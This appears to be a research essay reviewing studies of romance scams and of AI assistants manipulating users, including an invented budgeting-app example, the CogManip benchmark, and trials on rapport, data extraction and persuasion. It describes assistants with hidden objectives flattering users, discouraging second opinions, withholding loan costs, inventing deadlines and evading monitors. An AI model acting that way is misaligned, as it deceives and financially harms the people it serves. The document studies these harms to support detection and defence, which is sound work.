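Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds, guarded sites in South-East Asia where criminal syndicates house and often imprison their workers. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held higher positions, such as team leader or money launderer. The researchers also interviewed five victims. They divide the scam into three phases: Hook (contact and screening), Line (trust-building) and Sinker (taking the money). The table shows roughly how the four accounts correspond.

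| What happens | Whitty, five stages | Whitty, seven stages | Asyalı and colleagues | Gressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim hopes for a partner | | 1 | | |
| Attractive profile, first contact | 1 | 2 | Hunting | Hook |
| Trust-building | 2 | 3 | Raising | Line |
| First serious request for money | 3 | 4 | Killing | Sinker |
| Further requests | 3 | 5 | Killing | Sinker |
| Sexual abuse | 4 | 6 | | |
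| Victim learns of the fraud | 5 | | | |
| Second fraud on the same victim | After 5, unnumbered | 7 | | |

The researchers mapped who did what in one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using floor plans sketched by trafficked workers and staffing figures confirmed by personnel officers. About 87% of the staff worked on the first two phases. The other 13%, about 40 people, took the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else. These figures cover only one division and count staff, not messages or hours. But insiders from other compounds described the same arrangement, in which junior workers had to pass a victim to senior staff once they had won the victim's trust. The last phase is short and requires improvisation, and a mistake there can waste weeks of work.

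The junior workers also screened people. In the first few conversations they collected details such as age, job, family, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team decided whether to continue. They dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept expressing doubts. If scammers generally give up on persistent doubters, the people who lose money are disproportionately those who can be persuaded, so Whitty's evidence about doubts is a poor guide to how most people would respond.

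### How far automation has gone

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024, when the researchers added questions about AI, reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted text in and out of it to polish their tone, translate messages, and draft replies based on the victim's earlier messages. Face-swapping software for brief video calls was also routine. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees mentioned more ambitious experiments, such as generating varied opening messages or using a model to help one worker run several conversations at once.

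Nobody described a system that handled the whole trust-building phase on its own. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for API access to a model. Gressel and colleagues expect scammers to fully automate the first two phases as prices fall and police raid more compounds, but still use people to take the money at the end. Their seven-day experiment suggests that a model could win the necessary trust.

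Reports from 2026 show a larger role for software. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, draws on interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and examines two sets of tools they used. One uses language models to help translate between more than 100 languages. The other manages conversations across 15 platforms, generates automatic replies, keeps track of targets and passes them from one scammer to another. Interpol officials quoted in The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) say that cheap AI tools are helping scam centres reach more people faster, even as governments try to close the centres.

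*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. He said he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in a month, or more than 1,600 a day, so most of them can have received little more than an opening message. Supervisors with electric batons walked the room while he worked. His software used American companies' AI models, but automatic replies were evidently not yet good enough, or cheap enough, to replace him.

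### What is visible before the loss

Someone reading one of these conversations from the start would see mostly affectionate small talk. The request for money would come late or, after a handover, from a different writer. Gressel and colleagues found that commercial content filters largely fail on this material. A change of writer might show up in the style, but using a language model to rewrite every message in the same tone would tend to hide it.

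Smaller requests come earlier, when the scammer asks about the victim's finances, for a present, and to continue the conversation elsewhere. The move to a private channel comes early in both Whitty's interviews and the compounds' routine. Workers in the compounds presented it as a matter of privacy. The move begins to isolate the victim and takes the conversation out of reach of the first platform's safeguards. Asyalı and colleagues suggest that platforms show a warning when someone proposes the move. Genuine couples leave dating sites too, so the request is a weak sign of a scam on its own and a stronger one when combined with questions about savings.

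Moving the conversation from the dating site to a messaging app also splits the evidence between companies. The dating site has a record of the introduction. The messaging app carries the weeks of trust-building, but encryption may prevent its operator from reading the messages. The bank sees only a customer making a payment.

Scammers can also cut victims off from advice. In a study reviewed by Lazarus and colleagues, Cassandra Cross and colleagues found isolation and other forms of psychological abuse familiar from domestic violence in the accounts of 21 victims. Some of the criminals Whitty described told women that the money in the bags was not entirely legal, which made them afraid to go to the police. They said this after the first payments but before many of the later ones. Often, though, victims rejected good advice from friends without such pressure, so a warning is more likely to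 work before the victim has a relationship to defend.

Whitty advises online daters to insist on meeting within a month and to move on if the other person keeps finding reasons not to. This test doesn't require judging anyone's sincerity, and a scammer posing as somebody else can't easily pass it. A video call is no longer an adequate substitute, because scam compounds routinely swap faces. But a month would have been too long for Fiona, and far too long for anyone on Koorimannil's four-day schedule. Whitty's other rule, never to send money to someone met online, applies however quickly the scam moves, although people are least inclined to follow it when they are being asked for money.

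## Which of these stages can appear in a conversation with an AI assistant?

Maurer counted ten steps in a confidence game, Mitnick four phases and Whitty seven stages, but most of them fit into one sequence. The manipulator learns about the person, builds rapport, becomes the preferred source of advice, tries a small request, makes the main request, answers doubts, and then continues or ends the relationship. These accounts of human manipulators mostly treat becoming the preferred source of advice as part of building trust, but it deserves its own row here because many people use assistants for advice.

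All seven stages can appear in a conversation with an assistant. Each leaves a cue that a reader could look for, though the cue also has an innocent explanation.

| Stage | Con artist or scammer | AI assistant | Observable cue | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about the person | Eavesdrops in hotels, asks about savings and family | Asks about money, mood and habits, or draws on earlier chats | Questions the task does not need | Good advice depends on circumstances |
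| Build rapport | Finds shared interests, writes every morning | Praises, sympathises, recalls personal details | Praise or sympathy out of proportion to what the user wrote | Ordinary politeness, or a user who is upset |
| Become the preferred source of advice | Gives the victim reasons to keep friends and bankers out of it | Claims to understand the user best, plays down other advice | Remarks that discourage a second opinion | The other advice really is wrong |
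| Try a small request | Asks for a present, a trial stake or a move to a private channel | Asks for a linked account, a free trial or a daily check-in | A small commitment that does little for the user | The product needs the data to work |
| Make the main request | Asks for the savings | Urges a purchase, a disclosure, a belief or a longer stay | A recommendation without its full cost or the alternatives | The product suits the user, and the answer is brief |
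| Answer doubts | Sends forged papers, changes the story, asks for less | Reassures, treats the doubt as nerves, mentions a deadline | A reply to the user's feelings that skips the question | The user is anxious and wants comfort |
| Keep or close the relationship | Consoles the victim, returns for more or disappears | Proposes another session, makes leaving feel unkind | A new offer or an emotional appeal when the user says goodbye | A follow-up is useful |

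Personal questions and sympathy are weak evidence of manipulation on their own. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation when an assistant discourages a second opinion or answers a question about cost with reassurance.

### Where the comparison with con artists fails

A con artist has to find a victim and start the conversation, but the user of an AI assistant starts it themselves, usually with a problem to solve, and often trusts the assistant already. Shen and colleagues recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK, 72% of whom used AI frequently or daily. The participants tended to trust AI for information but were warier of relying on its advice or telling it personal things.

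*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use, describes a group of conversations in which people consulted an assistant about medicine, law, parenting and work over 40 to more than 300 exchanges. Some asked whether to shower or eat first. Such users already prefer the assistant as an adviser before any hidden objective comes into play, so it could make its main request in the first reply of the day, and a monitor that looked for weeks of grooming beforehand would find none.

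Asking about the user is also part of the assistant's job. A budgeting assistant needs the user's income and rent, whereas a mule buyer has no good reason to find out how much cash a rancher can raise in two days. A monitor therefore needs information about the task to judge whether a question is suspicious.

The assistant may have no plan, either. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that flattering, agreeable replies increase people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. Users' approval of such replies can make later models more sycophantic, so dependence can grow without anyone intending it.

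The last stage can develop without a plan too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, and after the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest of the conversation was over 50% longer. When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it too within the next three messages.

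These figures show a correlation in a small group of people who had all come to harm. Someone already attached to a chatbot will probably write both more romantic messages and more messages overall. The pattern in the logs is not enough on its own to infer a hidden objective, since a chatbot that mirrors a lonely user could produce much the same transcript.

The operator may want data or the user's time instead of a payment. If it wants a purchase, the main request is recognisable, but the user may see nothing odd about it. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book with a chat assistant's help. One version of the assistant only listed sponsored books first, while another, with an identical interface, had instructions to nudge people towards those books.

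If the operator wants data, many small disclosures can replace the main request. Shen and colleagues had participants discuss, among other questions, whether companies can be trusted with their data. The hidden incentive for that question favoured the belief that companies generally act in users' best interests, which makes later disclosures easier without asking for any. If the operator wants the user's time, the objective is to keep the relationship going, and there may never be a moment when the user visibly loses something.

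A legitimate operator also has no reason to disappear with the money, because it wants customers to come back. Its assistant is therefore more likely to move on to the next offer than to end the relationship.

### A budgeting assistant with a loan to sell

In an invented example, Ruth, a care worker, uses the assistant in a budgeting app because her money runs out before payday. She owes £900 on a credit card and has about £150 a month to spare. The operator earns a commission on loans from a partner company, and its system prompt tells the assistant to guide users towards these loans without mentioning the commission. The partner's £3,000 loan, repaid over three years at an annual rate of 29.9%, would cost Ruth about £122 a month and about £4,380 in all.

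The table summarises the assistant's eight messages over two weeks. The last column gives the replies of an equally warm assistant that has no loan to sell. The app stores earlier messages in both cases.

| Day | Stage | With the hidden objective | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn about the person | Asks about income, rent and debts, and whether she finds it hard to ask her family for money | Asks about income, rent and debts, and which bills worry her most |
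| 2 | Build rapport | Says that many people avoid looking at these figures and that it took courage to write them down | Says the same |
| 4 | Become the preferred source of advice | Ruth's sister has suggested a free debt adviser. Says that her sister means well but has not seen the figures, and that Ruth can bring any money worry to the app first | Says that her sister's idea is a good one, and offers to prepare a one-page summary for the adviser |
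| 6 | Try a small request | Asks her to run a loan eligibility check, which is free and commits her to nothing | Asks her to list her subscriptions, and finds one she has forgotten |
| 9 | Make the main request | Her car needs a £600 repair. Suggests the £3,000 loan, which would pay the garage, clear the card and give her room to breathe, for £122 a month | Says that this is rotten timing, and suggests asking the garage to accept four payments of £150 |
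| 10 | Answer doubts | Ruth says the interest looks high. Replies that feeling nervous is natural after such a hard year, and that worry is what has kept her stuck | Ruth fears the garage will refuse. Says that asking can feel awkward, and explains how to compare the total cost of borrowing £600 elsewhere |
| 12 | Answer doubts | Ruth wants to ask her sister. Says that the offer ends tonight and that she has earned the right to decide for herself | Ruth wants to ask her sister. Says that this is sensible and that nothing needs deciding today |
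| 14 | Keep or close the relationship | Ruth has taken the loan. Congratulates her, and proposes a weekly chat and a look at a larger credit limit | The garage has agreed. Says she handled it well, and suggests looking at the budget again after payday |

As in Daniel's case, a reader can't tell the two conversations apart by tone. Both assistants collect private information, praise Ruth, make a small request before a larger one and suggest a later conversation. The second message is the same in both. The question about asking her family for money is slightly odd on day 1, but a careful adviser might ask it to find out whether she has any help.

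The two assistants first differ substantially on day 4, when one welcomes outside advice and the other discourages it. The discouraging remark is mild, and nobody has mentioned a loan yet. The eligibility check on day 6 is a clearer sign of where the conversation is heading, and it resembles the small first request in Freedman and Fraser's experiments.

By day 9 the manipulation is visible in what the assistant leaves out. Ruth needs at most £1,500 to pay for the repair and clear the card, half of what the assistant suggests borrowing. It gives the accurate monthly payment but not the total. When she asks about the interest, it talks about her nerves. The made-up deadline on day 12 is the only plain falsehood in the eight messages, and it comes after most of the persuading.

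Recommending a loan would not be manipulative in itself. If the garage refused instalments and Ruth needed the car to get to work, an honest assistant might suggest borrowing £600. It would tell her the full cost, compare lenders and disclose any commission. Real conversations would be less tidy than this example. If Ruth asked about loans on the first day, some stages would merge and others would disappear.

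### The order of tactics in CogManip

CogManip, which Yue and colleagues released in June 2026, tests whether manipulative tactics appear in a particular order. It has 1,000 scenarios, 200 in each of five areas: emotional support, decisions near the edge of the rules, public issues, consumer advice and life planning. In one of the examples the researchers based the scenarios on, a person close to retirement who cannot accept any loss must choose between bank deposits and riskier investments.

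The language model GPT-4o plays the user, and 13 models each play the assistant, in a total of 13,000 four-turn dialogues. Before each reply, the assistant writes out its reasoning, which the simulated user cannot see. Another copy of GPT-4o, acting as judge, then reads both the reasoning and the replies and scores each of 15 strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150.

Early in the dialogues, the assistants tended to frame the problem by redefining terms to avoid clear judgements, agreeing with the user's mistaken views, and attributing outside problems to the user's sensitivity or narrow outlook. Invented facts and fake authority were most common in the middle, as were feigned concessions, in which the assistant gives way on something minor to win goodwill. The assistants encouraged dependence and applied emotional pressure mainly towards the end.

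This partly matches the human sequence. Early agreement resembles rapport, and the invented facts serve the same purpose as the con man's tale. But con artists usually isolate their victims before asking for serious money, whereas in CogManip, dependence came late. This is probably because the simulated user raises a decision in the first turn, so the assistant has no time to become the preferred adviser before it starts steering the user.

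The most common strategies, each averaging above 3 out of 10, were insincere praise and sympathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and pretending to be neutral. Flatly denying the user's experience and refusing to back down after the user pointed out an error never appeared in the 13,000 dialogues. The manipulation the judge found was therefore mostly compatible with a polite conversation. Flattery and dependence were most frequent in emotional support, while consumer advice, life planning and public issues had the highest totals.

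*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) reports a similar opening in a smaller simulation, in which assistants were told to lead simulated users towards decisions that contradicted the users' own goals. When the assistants could plan first, they commonly agreed with the user, then stressed the risks of what the user wanted, and gradually introduced an alternative. About 37% of the plans contained wording associated with small steps that lead to larger ones, though a keyword count is a crude measure.

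Planning made the attempts much more successful. After a single recommendation, simulated users accepted 15% of the planned attempts and 2% of the unplanned ones, in which the assistant tended to contradict the user outright. With one more exchange, these figures rose to 36% and 6%. The extra exchange let the assistant adapt and gave the user a second chance to accept, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

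### Differences between models

Four of the 13 models in CogManip had average total manipulation scores above 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their scores did not differ significantly from one another, but each was significantly higher than those of the other nine models. These four were also among the five most capable models tested, according to a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. GPT-5.4, the other model in the top five, ranked second on the leaderboard but had a lower manipulation score, so more capable models are not always more manipulative.

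Yue and colleagues then changed the instructions for two of the models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to prioritize a particular outcome, such as steering the user to one option or prolonging the dialogue, its score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 points and its score for emotional pressure by 0.36. When they told it to respect the user's autonomy, the two scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. With GPT-5.4, neither change had much effect on how well the simulated user resisted. The effect of an operator's instructions can therefore vary greatly between models.

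A model's ranking for manipulation depends on the task, so it is not a good measure of the model's character. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models on tasks that included bargaining, debating, selling a product and sitting on a committee. It ranked the models on each of five tasks by how much they manipulated when their instructions permitted it. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 would mean no relation. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. With only six models, the correlation between any two tasks is imprecise, but four of the ten correlations were negative, which is hard to reconcile with a stable tendency.

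Their tasks were mostly games and office exercises, which are quite different from a worried person asking for advice. A firm choosing a model for a budgeting app would learn more from testing it on budgeting conversations, with the firm's own system prompt, than from any general ranking.

### How far to trust the CogManip result

The frequencies in CogManip are probably too high because its users are simulated. Its instructions tell the user model to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant touches on one of its weaknesses, so the users' susceptibility is partly built in. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found the simulators excessively cooperative, with little realistic frustration. Akbulut and colleagues ran conversations with both real and simulated users and found manipulative cues more often in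 the simulated ones. The order of tactics might still be the same with real users.

The judge's instructions are a more serious reason to doubt the order. They say that even slight signs count, that the judge should not give a zero lightly, and that a strategy may begin in the first turn and take effect in the third. A judge told that tactics may unfold over several turns is more likely to find that they do. Some definitions also favour a sequence. For example, one sign of encouraging dependence is withholding solutions for at least two turns in a row, which cannot appear in a first reply. But the definition of evasive wording has a similar condition, and that strategy still came early, so the definitions cannot explain the whole pattern.

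Fourteen people scored a sample of the dialogues as a check. After adjustment for how harshly each person scored, their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.459. This is well above chance, but the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones.

The same judge rated how well each simulated user resisted, and those ratings fell as the manipulation scores rose (correlation about -0.89). This is weak evidence about real people, because one model produced both sets of ratings from the same transcript. Shen and colleagues ran several automated tests for manipulative tactics on conversations with real participants, and the results were almost unrelated to how much the participants' beliefs had changed.

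CogManip's standard prompt gave each assistant a hidden goal, described the user's weaknesses and asked the assistant to assess its strategy before every reply. The scores therefore measure how models behave when an operator sets them up to steer people. Yue and colleagues suggest that some of DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics arose spontaneously, but a test using this kind of prompt cannot establish that.

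The order is an average over thousands of dialogues, and an individual dialogue may not follow it. The dialogues are also very short, at four turns each, so "late" means the third or fourth reply. Ruth's assistant had not mentioned the loan offer itself by its fourth message, so a test that stopped there would have recorded some warmth, a remark about her sister and a free eligibility check.

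## Does rapport with a chatbot make people comply?

Experiments with real people give fairly good evidence that many will act on a chatbot's request or suggestion. The evidence that rapport makes them do so is weaker, because most of the experiments changed other things along with the chatbot's warmth. Simulated users like those in CogManip can't show whether friendliness changes what a real person does.

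### A week of messages, then a request

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam-compound insiders, also ran the experiment closest to a scam. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners on WhatsApp. One partner was a person and the other was a language model posing as one, but the researchers didn't reveal this until the end. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

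About 46% of the volunteers (roughly ten people) installed the model's app, and 18% (roughly four) installed the human's. In questionnaires, they also reported trusting the model more than the human overall (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would appear about seven times in a thousand if people trusted the two equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and for feeling connected in conversation (p = 0.020). The model also scored higher on reliability, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.076).

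The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model. One called it a very good listener, and another described its company as "almost addictive".

Some volunteers briefly suspected that this partner was a machine, usually because he seemed to know so much. One asked him whether he was using AI to write his replies, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the model forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, the volunteer accepted a casual apology.

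After the researchers told the volunteers that exactly one of their two partners was a model, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret oddities they had explained away at the time. The question had also become easier, because the volunteers could now compare the two partners, and guessing would have been right half the time.

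The study was small, and 10 of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew. The researchers say these people left for unrelated reasons, but if people who disliked their partners were more likely to leave, those who stayed would be unusually trusting. The difference in installations is also less certain than the percentages make it look. Ten people installed the model's app and four installed the human's. A standard test for paired choices gives p = 0.03 if all four also installed the model's app, but p rises above 0.05 if even one of them did not.

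The model recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have just preferred the productivity app. The human partners had only six hours of training and texted as part of their regular work, and an experienced scammer might have done better. But the model's replies came mainly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and models in late 2026 are far more capable.

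A more basic problem is that both partners compared in the experiment spent a week building rapport. Nobody received the model's request on the first day, so the results don't show how many people would have installed a free app for a polite stranger. The volunteers also believed that both partners were human, which users of an assistant normally would not.

### Empathy and personal data

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each combining one of four conversational styles with one of three language models. Participants could talk about anything they liked, and learned only afterwards that the study was about how much they would reveal.

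Three of the versions sought personal data. The direct version asked for it. The benefit-based version was supposed to help with the user's request before asking. The reciprocal version did the same but added empathy, reassurance and short stories about other people's experiences. The benign version had no instruction to collect anything. The researchers used a program to count the personal details in each conversation, across 103 categories ranging from age to credit card number.

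| Version | Personal data disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Trust | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least, mostly close to none | Low | Baseline | 3 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign | Lowest of the three that sought data | Same as benign | 4 |
| Benefit-based | Most, level with direct | Higher than benign and reciprocal | Lower than benign | 17 |
| Direct | Most, level with benefit-based | Higher than benign and reciprocal | Lower than benign and reciprocal | 16 |

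All the differences in disclosure were statistically significant (p < 0.001) except the one between the direct and benefit-based versions. The empathetic chatbot obtained less data than the blunt ones, but the data was probably more accurate. The last column covers 40 people whose answers the researchers could check, mostly against recruitment records. They came from a sample of those who admitted giving false details.

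People also objected less to the empathetic, reciprocal version. Nobody reported discomfort with it, though a few people found its stories inauthentic. Participants expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct version, which one said made them feel "like I was being interrogated," and in 19% of those with the benefit-based version.

Zhan and colleagues emphasise that the reciprocal chatbot collected more personal details than the benign one while seeming just as trustworthy. But the benign chatbot seldom asked for such details, so much of that gap may come simply from asking. The three data-seeking versions asked about equally often, so comparing them better shows what empathy adds. Empathy seems to have made people less wary than the other two approaches did, without making them disclose more. A monitor that relied on users' complaints would therefore be least likely to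 catch the version that obtained the most truthful answers.

Conversation itself also seems to make people disclose more. In a separate test, the researchers offered people a form to fill in before the chat in return for a more personalised experience. On the form, 24% gave at least some personal data, compared with more than 90% in conversations with the data-seeking chatbots.

Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often details of their health and income. They were also experienced paid survey-takers, who may be more used to answering such questions than most people. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about information people normally keep private.

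### A hidden objective, with and without a list of tactics

An operator may not need to tell its assistant how to manipulate people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions to make with an assistant's help. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that might not exist and one with ongoing subscription fees.

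Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o. One was neutral, a second had a hidden objective of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same objective plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective plus tactics |
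|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for harmful purchases with the first two versions, a smaller but still large gap.

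Supplying the tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched, but it may have made the assistant easier to suspect. Among people choosing products, 28.9% of those using the third version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked about one, compared with 13.2% for the second version and none for the neutral one. Suspicion was much rarer in the emotional decisions, at under 10% for every version. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, including 86.8% of those who chose products with the second version.

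The third version, which was given a list of tactics, mostly used pleasant ones. It tried to make the person feel good in 45.8% of its replies in the emotional conversations and 29.8% in the financial ones, and used guilt trips in about 5% and 2%. But the second version was just as effective without the list, so these counts don't show that pleasantness was what persuaded people.

The phrase "a hidden objective alone" also slightly understates what the second version had to work with. It had each participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the associated weaknesses, and it was free to devise its own tactics. Sabour and colleagues therefore showed that a capable model can steer people without being given tactics, but not that it can do so without using any. An inspector who searched system prompts for named techniques would miss this version, even though its goal is written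 in the prompt.

The participants were also playing a user in a made-up situation and had no money at stake, so they may have followed the assistant more readily than they would with their own savings.

### What a month of warmth does

Ten turns are hardly enough for an attachment to form. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, made five versions of the model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, professed feelings and showed a keen interest in the user. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy.

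The table compares the average effects of the two assignments, in points on 100-point scales. Reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions and acting on its advice.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding model | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
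| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |

The warmer versions also made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. But people did not find them more helpful, and reliance rose only slightly. Reliance is the measure closest to compliance, and the topic affected it about three times as much as the model's manner did. So a fairly formal assistant helping someone through a divorce may gain more influence than a charming one discussing tax policy.

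People became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model, while the most effusive version put them off. On the study's scale, attachment peaked at 0.5, the most effusive version was at 1, and a typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3. A monitor that checked only for gushing affection would tend to flag a style that users already resist.

The appeal of the warmer versions also faded, with people rating them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Participants' sadness at parting rose over the same month. Across all the versions, 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one. The warmer versions did not measurably improve people's emotional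 or social health.

At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, although this comparison was not randomized. The trial shows that warmth can produce feelings a manipulator might exploit. But the model never used this attachment to ask for anything, so the trial doesn't show how many people would then agree to a request.

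### Warm wording on its own

Two 2026 trials varied the warmth of a chatbot's wording while keeping its facts or arguments the same, with opposite results. The first, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a flood-defence budget that experts recommended. A GPT-5.4 assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The warm version added greetings, praise for the user's questions and emojis. Some participants also received explanations that referred to their jobs or hobbies.

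Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale than it did with the plain assistant. Tailored explanations alone had a similar effect, but an assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. Decisions hardly varied between versions, with 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget changing their minds. Participants also did not trust the warm assistant more.

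In the second trial, people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm than when it was neutral, even though they were free to search the web. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions along with the chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. The warm answers were reworded versions of the neutral ones and made the same claims.

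The results may differ because participants in the two trials had different amounts of information to judge by. Someone who doesn't know whether dolphins or elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror may be swayed by the chatbot's manner. Participants in the budget trial had an expert assessment and a set of counterarguments to weigh, and may have taken the praise as a sign that the assistant was trying to win them over. Neither trial tested this explanation.

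Both trials probably understate what warmth can do, because people already found the neutral chatbots fairly warm, rating them 4.5 and 4.8 out of 7. The whole session was also short, typically 12 minutes in the first trial and about 20 in the second, so praise and emojis probably built much less rapport than Gressel and colleagues' model did in a week.

### Facts change opinions, but do they win requests?

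The strongest evidence against the importance of rapport comes from a study of political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with language models that were instructed to persuade them and used one of several strategies. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

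Supplying facts and evidence was the most successful strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the study's conditions. The claims did not all have to be true. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78%.

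Personalisation, by contrast, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. This is little evidence about rapport, because the models tailored their arguments to people's existing views and, in some versions, to details such as age and party, which can be done without any friendliness. Deep canvassing is a closer comparison because it relies on listening without judgement and exchanging personal experiences. It was less persuasive than the basic instruction, which counts against the idea that rapport persuades people, at least in a nine-minute conversation about policy.

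Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, that tested both. Participants talked with a model about a real petition, which they could then sign on a separate website with their name and email address. Compared with a conversation about something neutral, talking about the petition raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

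The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These correlations are imprecise because there were few conditions, but the results for information show a similar pattern. Where participants said they had learned more, their opinions had shifted more, but they were no more likely to have signed.

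Information was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Starting with small commitments and building up to larger ones, as in the lawn-sign experiment, raised it by 20.6 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The *Science* finding about facts does not fully apply to requests, even political ones.

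It may carry over even less to a request like the loan in Ruth's budgeting app. People risk nothing by changing a political opinion and very little by signing a petition, but Ruth would have to commit more than £4,000. She might want facts about the loan first, but she can't easily check whether the assistant has left something out, so her decision depends partly on whether she trusts it. None of the eight petition strategies involved building a relationship first, so the experiment can't show how much that trust would increase compliance.

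The petition conversations worked mainly on people who already supported the cause. Scammers similarly look for people who are already inclined to say yes. An assistant may not have to look for them, since some users, like Ruth, already need money before they hear about a loan.

All eight strategies increased signing, and the best and worst were only 7.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to talk to the AI, and they suggest that the main obstacle to this kind of persuasion may be getting people to engage with it at all. Rapport could matter most in getting people to engage. Gressel and colleagues' volunteers wrote far more to the model than to the human, and after a month with Kirk and colleagues' warmer versions, people were keener to seek out AI companionship in future. Friendliness may add little to the effect of any single request but give an assistant many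 more chances to make requests.

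## Do assistants behave this way without being told to?

Assistants can learn to flatter people, agree with their mistakes and make it awkward to end a conversation, all without being told to. The evidence that they develop hidden objectives on their own is weaker, and so far there is very little evidence that they plan manipulation in stages.

The same sentence from an assistant can come from a habit, a hidden objective or a staged plan. Suppose a budgeting assistant with no loan to sell tells Ruth not to worry about what her sister thinks. If it says this sort of thing to everyone because users liked such replies during training, it has a harmful habit. A hidden objective is more likely if the assistant says such things only when they help bring about some result, such as a longer conversation, and tries something else when they fail. In a staged plan, earlier messages would also have to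 set up later ones.

### How approval turns into flattery

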